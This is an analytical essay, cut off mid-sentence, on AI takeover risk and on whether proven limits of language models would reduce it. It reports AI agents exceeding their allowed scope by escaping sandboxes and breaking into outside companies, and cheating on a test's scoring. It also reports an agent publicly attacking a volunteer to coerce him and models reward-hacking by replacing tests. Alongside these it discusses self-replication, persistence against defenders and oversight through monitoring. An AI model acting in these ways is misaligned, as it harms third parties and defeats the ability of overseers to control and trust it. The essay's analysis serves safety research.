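In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. There they gained control of servers, obtained login details for other systems and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

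The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned an internal software service into a message board. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). On the board they shared discoveries, divided up work and asked each other for help. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

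OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse attacks in order to measure the most they could do. It had also left out the filters and monitoring that it uses with customers. In later tests, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

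The agents were trying to solve the test they had been set, not to preserve themselves. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, which was wasted effort because OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

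This is stronger evidence against the proposed limits than any benchmark. The agents made many mistakes and got in each other's way, but when one failed, others could carry on from its notes. The board also gave them a shared memory that outlasted any single agent, even though their weights did not change during the test. They found flaws that could not have been in their training data, although the flaws may have resembled known ones.

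### The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

The OpenAI incident led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A later search found a fourth case, from January 2026. Claude did not break out of the test environment, because Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had mistakenly left it connected to the internet while the instructions said there was no access. The models used basic techniques, and they ran without the safeguards of the released versions.

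They reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that it had reached a real company and continued its attack.
- **Claude Mythos 5** reasoned that it was in a simulation and published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- **An internal research model** stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although in most reruns from earlier points it continued.

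Claude Mythos 5 also tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It failed to get the money, but then found a free email service that did not require a phone number. This was a real attempt at the first part of RepliBench, and it shows why a single barrier may not be enough to stop a model.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In a later, more thorough assessment, it withdrew its claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

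Meta disclosed a similar case the following week. CTV News reported that an error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a security test, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Anthropic and Meta cases are weaker evidence of an ability to escape than OpenAI's, because the models already had a way out. They are still evidence that agents can break into real companies' systems without anyone helping them or intending it.

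### A harder network

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks, and its designers did not plant a way in. It is a much harder target than the weak ones that replication tests are often criticized for using. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

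GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start.

The result is strong evidence that an agent can find its own way through a well-built network, which counts against a strict dependence on training data. The most important caveat is that there were no defenders, so it is little evidence of whether the agent would have stayed unnoticed for those five hours.

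Some targets are still too hard for these models to break. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. A developer that protected its weights to the Elite standard might therefore keep such an agent from taking them, at least for now. But the score on hard challenges more than doubled from one model to the next, so an architectural limit does not seem to be holding it down.

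### Surviving while people try to stop it

A group of copies survives if each one produces, on average, at least one working copy before somebody shuts it down. In the Palisade tests, an attempt took up to an hour. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and at that rate a copy would need about three attempts, or up to three hours, to replace itself. A larger Qwen model succeeded 6% of the time on its third target in a row, and at that rate a copy would need up to about 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

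The calculation that the copies would spread easily assumes an endless supply of servers as weak as the ones in the test, all with suitable chips. Such servers are rare, and the copies would use up the easiest ones first. The largest models would have even fewer places to run, because they need more hardware. The 10-day figure also comes from ordinary intrusions. Companies would look much harder once they knew that a rogue model was spreading, and a stolen server running a large language model at full power is fairly easy to notice.

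Frozen weights would help defenders, but perhaps not much. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that copies its own weights makes a perfect copy, so the copies do not evolve. But Air and colleagues found that agents with the same weights transferred and set up their copies in many different ways, so defenders could not rely on one pattern.

The OpenAI incident is the closest thing to a real test of persistence. Agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May. Some staff noticed, but those in charge of the security response did not yet understand what the agents were doing. On 5 July the security team began a clean-up that removed stolen login details and, as a side effect, wiped the message board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to the internet and rebuilt the board. They continued until 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the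 runs. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems.

The agents survived a clean-up by people who did not know what they were dealing with, but people who did know were able to stop them. They were also easy to stop because they ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could end the runs and restrict access to the main model's weights. A copy on someone else's computers would have been harder to shut down, and no agent in these incidents is known to have made one.

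| Part | On real systems | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out of a sandbox | Yes, at OpenAI, with reduced safeguards | Yes |
| Obtaining money or computers | Agents took over outside servers, and one tried and failed to get money | Yes for computers, but models failed the identity check in 2025 |
| Copying the weights out | Not in these incidents | Yes, for open models whose files the agent could read |
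| Running on other computers | Agents ran commands on outside servers, but no copies of themselves | Yes, on weakly defended servers |
| Persisting there | For days, until people understood what was happening | For a few hours, with nobody trying to stop it |
| Lasting survival against people trying to stop it | No | No |

Escape itself is therefore now within reach of language models, whatever their limits. An argument that they are too limited to cause a loss of control now has to show that they can't manage the later parts, above all lasting survival, or that they lack the further abilities a takeover would require, which the risk researcher Seth Baum has listed ("How a proven limit would change the estimated risk"). Compounding errors and frozen weights are the proposed limits most relevant to survival, but neither has been proven to prevent it. There is no known example of lasting survival,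 but this is weak evidence that models are incapable of it, since none of the agents in these incidents was trying to survive.

A human accomplice could also supply some of what an agent lacks, for instance by passing an identity check or renting servers under a real name. With such help, a copy could survive for a long time without having all four abilities itself. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use such agents than about agents acting on their own.

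## How a proven limit would change the estimated risk

Agents have broken out of sandboxes, but none is known to have survived for long while people were trying to stop it. A proven architectural limit might keep future agents from surviving longer. How much it would lower the overall risk depends on which abilities it rules out and how much of the danger comes from systems that don't need those abilities.

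### Baum's risk analysis

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) compared the abilities an AI system may need to take over the world with those that language models had at the time. In a takeover catastrophe, the most extreme form of loss of control, people can no longer shut the AI systems down or decide their own future, and the outcome is extinction or something similarly bad.

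Baum lists six abilities, based on a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and adds a seventh factor, dangerous goals. A system's goals are dangerous if pursuing them would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe, even as a side effect. The formula is

*R* = *P*ₜ × *P*ₖ

*R* is the risk. *P*ₜ is the probability that AI systems are able to take over, which depends on the six abilities. *P*ₖ is the probability of a catastrophe if they are able to, which depends on their goals. Baum gives no numbers, but if *P*ₜ were 20% and *P*ₖ were 50%, the risk would be 10%.

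An architectural limit would lower *P*ₜ, while alignment research mostly tries to lower *P*ₖ, but the two are connected. Baum considers the possibility that language models have no real understanding of the world, in which case they might never try to seize resources. A model like that probably couldn't take over even if it did try.

The six abilities support one another, so *P*ₜ is not simply the product of their scores. An agent that can talk an employee into revealing a password needs less skill at hacking, and one that earns money can pay others to do what it cannot. Baum warns that the six abilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, but finds it hard to imagine one without strategy.

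| Ability | Baum's judgement in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification: increasing its own abilities | Works in narrow areas, while people and their investments drive progress | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and people still choose most research directions |
| Strategy: planning towards distant goals against intelligent opponents | A major weakness, even on basic tasks | Agents shared out work and recovered from a clean-up, but also wasted days on a pointless goal |
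| Social manipulation: getting people to help | Promising, but prone to false or irrelevant statements | An agent publicly attacked a person to get a decision reversed |
| Hacking: finding and using security flaws | A useful tool for people, not an independent attacker | Agents broke into real companies without human help |
| Technology research: creating new technology to gain power over people | A tool for human scientists | Models proved famous conjectures and designed new proteins, for purposes people had chosen |
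| Economic productivity: earning income or replacing human work | Promising, but developers were losing a lot of money | Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row |

In 2024, Baum concluded that models had all six abilities to some degree but fell well short of the level needed for a takeover, above all in strategy. In one test, GPT-4 had to write a sentence that still made sense when its words were reversed. It wrote "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum also thought that limits of deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data, might keep later models from getting much closer. But because experts disagreed about those limits and models had already surprised them, Baum did not put the risk at zero.

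Hacking has changed most since then. Baum thought it mattered whether AI was a tool that helps human attackers or a system that attacks on its own, and in the break-ins of 2026, AI systems attacked on their own. Defenders have also used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

Baum wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if existing language models did most of the leading research on new ones. That is now partly true. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In October, METR estimated a doubling, which it tentatively credits mainly to AI.

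The evidence on the other abilities is weaker. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that proposed a change to a free software library and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a personal attack to pressure him into changing his mind. This attempt at coercion happened outside any test, but it was crude. The profits that Karpf mentions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) show that people will pay for the models' work, but the money belongs to Anthropic, and a model cannot spend it on a takeover.

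Strategy is still the least certain capability. The OpenAI agents kept going for weeks, but only against people who did not yet know what was happening, and nobody has seen an agent outplan opponents who knew. If one of the proposed limits holds, it would matter most for strategy.

Baum advised against drastic measures until warning signs appeared, and counted growth in any of the six abilities as a warning sign. By that standard, several have now appeared. The method still works, but its result for the models of 2024 does not apply to those of 2026.

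### Where the limit would have to lie

Baum sketches the risk as a curve that rises with model size and eventually levels off. If it levels off before models can take over, making them larger will never enable them to do so. If it levels off later, the limit would not prevent a takeover.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. Computers are faster than brains, developers can add hardware at will, and programs went from beating no professional Go players to beating all of them within about a year. These are good reasons to doubt a limit at exactly the human level, but they don't rule out a limit specific to language models.

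MIRI also expects weaker AI systems to have a strange mix of skills, some below human level and some above it. A model could therefore be worse than people at most things and still be better at the few skills an escape requires. For this reason, Baum avoids concepts such as human-level AI and directly examines the abilities required for a takeover.

The required level of ability also changes over time. It rises when companies fix their software and watch their networks more closely, and it falls when they give agents more access or come to depend on them. So even a permanent limit could keep people safe today but not in ten years.

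### A worked estimate

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that language models have a limit below the level that active loss of control requires. Suppose also that the risk of losing control of AI over some fixed period is 10% without such a limit and 2% with it. The total risk is then

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

If somebody proved that the limit holds, the estimate in this example would fall to 2%. That reduction is large and would matter for policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% probability of the worst outcome should lead governments to treat loss of control as a security priority. The proof would bring the estimate below 5%, though a 2% chance of an irreversible outcome is still worrying.

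| Chance that the limit holds | Total risk | Part of the total that comes from the limit not holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 5% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 99% | 2.08% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 2% | 0% |

Raising confidence in the limit from 50% to 90% lowers the estimated risk by 3.2 percentage points. Going from 90% to certainty lowers it by another 0.8 points, because most of the remaining risk no longer depends on the limit. Once confidence reaches 90%, work on the other dangers would do more good than a better proof.

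The 50% has to be the chance of a limit low enough to affect the risk, not just any limit. A theorem already shows that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, but it doesn't change the estimate, because agents can write out their reasoning and run programs.

The calculation also treats the risk as something people cannot influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to this view, which he compares to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. The effect of a proof would likewise depend on how developers respond to it. If they took it as a reason to stop monitoring their agents, the risk with the limit might rise from 2% to 5%, and the proof would then have lowered the total only from 6% to 5%.

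### What the remaining 2% contains

Some of the remaining risk is passive loss of control, in which people gradually come to depend on limited systems. In Baum's scenario, companies let language models run more and more of the economy. Once nobody oversees the models, they behave increasingly erratically, and people lose access to the resources they need to live. Unreliability would discourage some companies from depending on the models, but it would make the outcome worse for those that depended on them anyway.

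Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also consider a gradual loss of control more likely than a sudden one. An argument about what language models cannot do has little bearing on this danger, because people would hand over control to systems that were good enough for everyday work.

Another part of the risk comes from limited agents working together or with other software. A limit on one agent may not apply to a thousand, as the agents at OpenAI showed when they continued from each other's notes. Developers can also combine a language model with a program that makes up for its weaknesses. Baum's example is a 2022 Meta system that played Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate with and betray each other. A language model handled the negotiations while a separate algorithm did the planning. Baum thinks that if language models turned out to be incapable of strategy, a combined system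 like this might be the most likely way for AI to take over.

The rest of the risk comes from successors to language models. A limit on language models might not apply to a different design, and Byrnes expects such a design to arrive with less warning. But the limit would give people more time to prepare for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used that time for alignment. An architectural limit would provide such a delay without anyone having to agree to it, but only until someone found a way around the limit.

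### Many attempts at a small chance

If there is no strict limit, even a very unreliable agent can be a threat, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, as with pass@k. An agent with a 0.1% chance of success per independent attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Developers run their agents far more often than that.

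Developers and evaluators have observed very different frequencies. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would produce at least one such case about 90% of the time.

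At the other extreme, Anthropic initially found three break-ins at outside organisations in a search of about 141,000 records of test runs, or roughly one in 47,000. A test of 500 runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing behaviour that rare. These figures measure how often models took unauthorised actions, not how often they could survive outside their operators' control or take over. They also depend heavily on the test setup.

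Attempts are often not independent, so such calculations can overstate or understate the danger of repeated attempts. Copies of the same model, for example, tend to get stuck in the same place. The networks under attack can also differ. If only one network in ten has a flaw the agent can exploit, and each attempt on such a network succeeds 1% of the time, the average chance per attempt is still 0.1%. But 1,000 attempts on the same network have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, because nine networks in ten are safe however often the agent tries. If the agent can choose a different network each time, the chance goes back up to 63%.

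Agents can also learn from failures, through notes or a shared message board, so that later attempts are more likely to succeed. Defenders can learn from failures too, and a single one may be enough for them to stop all the other attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has some chance of alerting the operators, who then shut everything down. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the agent's chance of succeeding before anyone notices is as follows.

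| Chance that a failed attempt alerts the operators | Chance that the agent succeeds first |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

Unreliability therefore protects people mainly when somebody is watching. A model that usually fails gives operators many chances to catch it, but they have to record the failure, recognise what it means and respond in time. If nobody is monitoring the model, it can fail any number of times without being stopped. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

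Some failed attempts give no useful warning. If an agent runs an open model on a stranger's computer, no developer receives its logs. A company that discovers an attempt may also keep it secret, so agents at other companies can keep trying the same thing.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants have long used safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write similar ones. The simplest kind is an inability argument.

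"Safety case template for frontier AI" (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how such an argument could work for cyberattacks. The developer first describes the ways the model could cause serious harm. For each one, it chooses test tasks that any model capable of causing that harm would be able to do. It then tests the model and argues that, because the model fails these tasks, it could not cause the harm.

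For the argument to hold, the testers must have measured the best performance the model is capable of. They need to give it suitable tools, enough time and many attempts, and remove any safeguards that make it refuse. They also have to rule out sandbagging, where a model fails deliberately. The result must also remain valid after release, when users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools.

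Even perfect tests leave some uncertainty. If a model fails 500 independent attempts in a row, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.6%. At 0.6%, 1,000 further attempts would almost certainly produce a success. To rule out a success rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 consecutive failures. A proven architectural limit would be much stronger evidence, because it would cover prompts and tools nobody had tried.

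Inability arguments weaken as models improve and stop failing the tests. The developer then needs harder tests, which take longer to build and run, or a different argument. Anthropic's reports show this shift. The *2025 pilot risk report* treated the models' limits as strong reassurance, but mainly for harms that would require long and highly reliable work. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed limited reliability on complex tasks among its reasons for considering Claude Opus 4.6 safe.

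Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examined whether the model could reason without writing its thoughts down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends most on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being caught. This is much narrower than claiming that the models cannot do serious harm. A lack of evidence for dangerous behaviour is a good sign if the narrower claim is true, because Anthropic would probably have noticed such behaviour, but it means very little otherwise.

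One of the supporting claims still uses the broader inability argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that Anthropic judges its current models not yet capable enough. This reasoning has the same structure as LeCun's formula, and the post describes it as more of a heuristic than an argument.

Anthropic also argues that a model trying to do harm would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and that the company would detect at least one and could then prevent the harm. This argument works for reversible harms. But a model trying to copy itself to outside computers may need to succeed only once, so Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible harms.

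None of this depends on a permanent limit. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale as a weakness of its own case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, says that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. The commentary adds that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top scores on its best tests.

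Outside evaluators seem to rely even less on inability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run without their company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

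### What experts expect

Experts have disagreed about the limits of deep learning for years. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer asked AI researchers whether deep learning could lead to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Baum reports that they were divided, mainly over whether it can handle every type of intelligence. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

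A later survey found more doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its "Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research" (2025). About 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

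Putting this figure into the worked estimate as a 76% chance that the limit holds would be a mistake, because the share of experts who think something unlikely is not the probability that it won't happen. The question was also about general intelligence, which a system may not need to break into networks or make people dependent on it. "Current approaches" in early 2025 also did not include much of the training that produced the results of 2026.

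Surveys that ask about the danger itself give different results. In "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% when another version of the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. An outcome with a specified cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the estimate.

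In "Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?", Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can give a system the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

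Baum doubts that such surveys are very useful, because there may be no experts on how likely language models are to take over. Researchers know how their systems work now, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting an event with no precedent. The surveys are still useful for showing that many people who doubt that scaling is enough also take the danger seriously.

### The dispute of September 2026

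Cal Newport and Dario Amodei disagree sharply about what language models can become, but less about what they could do soon. Both published their views in September 2026, after current and former Anthropic staff publicly warned that AI could kill enormous numbers of people. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes the wider debate that followed.

Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence but still thinks language models can do harm. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and considers the attack on Hugging Face typical of what is to come. He says OpenAI took a common and mostly harmless technology, gave it dangerous features, removed the restrictions and ran a great many copies behind poor barriers. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will get through without crashing. He thinks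 such harm is entirely avoidable and wants outsiders to intervene because he does not trust the companies to change.

Two days later, Amodei called on companies to slow the development of more capable models because AI was speeding up the development of AI and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He thinks a more capable group that was just as misaligned could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

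Amodei does not explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months, and he has a commercial interest in how governments regulate the industry. Karpf agrees with him that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race.

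Even if Newport is right about superintelligence, Amodei could still be right about the botnet. To take over a large part of the internet, agents would have to hack more reliably than they do now and survive many people's attempts to remove them, but they would not have to be better than people at everything. The damage Amodei describes would far exceed $1.4 billion, the level at which Stix and colleagues stop calling an event a deviation.

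For the near future, the main open question is whether agents can survive against defenders who know about them. The deadline Amodei gave falls between March and September 2027. This question would remain open even if a proven limit ruled out superintelligence. A limit on how long agents can carry out a plan while people work against them would largely settle it, but nobody has proved one.

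## What a limit would mean for alignment research

A proven limit on language models would remove at most part of the danger. Developers would still need alignment research to make ordinary agents do what people ask, and a successor to language models might need it even more. How much of the research would become unnecessary depends on where the limit lies and which systems it applies to. A limit below the abilities that active loss of control requires would prevent language models from becoming dangerous in this way, but a limit above them would offer no protection. A later kind of system might also not have the same limit.

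The table compares four kinds of work. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a network. Theory that does not depend on the architecture covers questions such as which goals would let people correct or switch off any capable system.

| Kind of work | Limit below dangerous ability | Limit above dangerous ability | Limited language models, unlimited successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow intent | Still useful, because limited agents also cheat and exceed their instructions | Essential | Some methods may fail on a system that does not learn from human text |
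| Interpretability | Useful for finding faults, but rarely urgent | More valuable the less reasoning models write down | The tools may carry over, but findings about particular networks will not |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Needed to confirm the limit, then less often | Essential for knowing when to strengthen safeguards | Most tests carry over, because they measure what a system can do and not how it works |
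| Theory that does not depend on the architecture | Little value for language models | Valuable if it is ready in time | Most valuable, because researchers can start before the successor exists |

### Weak systems that do the wrong thing

Harish Tayyar Madabushi and Iryna Gurevych, who attribute emergent abilities to in-context learning, would expect language models to reach a limit before they gain dangerous abilities, and would change priorities accordingly. According to the University of Bath, their team concluded that developers can keep deploying language models without safety concerns, although people can still misuse them. Tayyar Madabushi called it "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats" and said that talk of them holds back a useful technology and distracts from real problems. Gurevych wanted future research to focus on other risks, such as fake news.

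Misuse deserves attention whether or not there is a limit, but this list leaves out harm that nobody intends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the user wants the harm, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. In the plan, harm that the system did not know it would cause counts as a mistake.

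Limited systems can be misaligned, and they can also make mistakes. The coding system that wiped a production database may have made a mistake, and so may the models that claimed to have finished RepliBench tasks they had not started. Cheating is harder to explain as a mistake. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes notes that early reinforcement learning used faulty training tasks in which models could succeed by lying and cheating, and did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted this. For example, if the reward depends on a program passing its tests, a model can earn it by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

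None of this takes superhuman ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's tests in June 2026, never managed to take over the simulated network Zero Energy.

A limit can even make cheating more likely, because an agent that cannot do a task honestly has more to gain from a shortcut. Before the breach of Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of one agent, who noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". So a developer certain that its agents could never take over would still have to train them to stop and report when a task is too hard.

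Preventing misuse also needs much of the same research. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent message has to put its developer's intent above its user's request, even when the user disguises the request.

Alignment research might do little to prevent passive loss of control, which could be the largest remaining danger if language models turned out to be too limited for a takeover. Shah and colleagues leave out what they call structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, because these often require new norms or institutions.

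### If the limit is too high to help

If language models can gain dangerous abilities before they reach a limit, the current research agenda would stay almost unchanged. Shah and colleagues plan for this case. They see no fundamental obstacle that would keep systems built with current methods at human level, and find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects people alive today to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

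Shah and colleagues prefer meththat developers can quickly add to their existing training, because there may be little time. Their first line of defence is to train the model to do what its developers intend. The second is to limit the damage if that fails, by restricting the model's access and monitoring it constantly, as a company would with an employee who might be working against it. They acknowledge that a more general theory could give stronger guarantees, but doubt it will be ready in time. Their choice is sensible if language models will soon become dangerous, but less so if the danger will come from a different kind of system.

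How far the limit lies above the dangerous abilities would also matter. Supervision gets harder as the gap between the system and its supervisor widens, so Shah and colleagues expect people to need AI help to oversee more capable systems. If models levelled off slightly above the best human experts, teams of people with AI assistance could probably still check most of their work, and nobody would need a theory of how to control something vastly more intelligent.

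Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was getting "really hard" and would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

### Research for a system that does not exist yet

Byrnes works on a different kind of system because he thinks much of what works on language models would fail on their successor. He argues that training on human preferences only nudges a language model towards the better of the behaviours it picked up in pretraining. A brain-like system would have no such behaviours to start from, so the reward would have to create all of them.

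Such a system would also keep learning while it worked, so it could pass every test and then change. A weaker AI could not easily supervise it. Suppose the system had spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. Even a supervisor that checked only one decision in a thousand would have to learn most of what the system had learned to judge that decision.

Byrnes therefore starts from the brain. He thinks the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms into people's innate rewards with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He wants to identify those lines long before anyone builds a brain-like system.

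Ryan Greenblatt, who later investigated the OpenAI breach, replied under the essay that several methods would still apply to a new design, naming training on human feedback, interpretability and control (safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned). He also expects developers to use language models as components of any new design, so the transition would be gradual and researchers could try their methods on the systems in between. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree mainly about training, since restricting a system's access to the internet depends little on how the system learns.

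Byrnes does not see the limits of language models as a reason to neglect them. He is not confident that they will fall short of general intelligence, so he supports thinking hard about what to do if they reach it. He also expects that language models able to do research as well as people would go on to invent the more dangerous successor.

A limit could make alignment harder by pushing developers away from a design that is relatively easy to align. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that current systems may be unusually safe. They learn a great deal about human values from text, which makes them easier to train to act on those values than a system that had only learned to win strategy games. Forethought still thinks takeover is less likely if advanced AI arrives later, because more people would have worked on the problem and AI would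 probably improve more slowly once it began doing its own research.

### A limit that helps oversight

One architectural limit makes alignment research easier. A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a forward pass, so it has to write out long chains of dependent reasoning, which people or other programs can read. A plan with many dependent stages would probably leave traces in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the opportunity to monitor this reasoning as valuable but fragile. It acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommends that developers consider how each change to a model affects people's ability to follow its reasoning.

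Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much reasoning can happen where people can't read it. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary calculations, such as adding two numbers, between two points that people can read. Calculations that run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums.

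For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they find that the depth for a text of *T* tokens is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*.

This gives a bound of about 11,520 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts, about 131,000 tokens, so a text 131 times as long raises the bound by only about 1%. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can chain together up to about 11 million calculations, but the chain has to pass through readable text 1,000 times.

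These bounds count elementary operations, so they don't show how elaborate a hidden plan could be. They are more useful for comparing designs:

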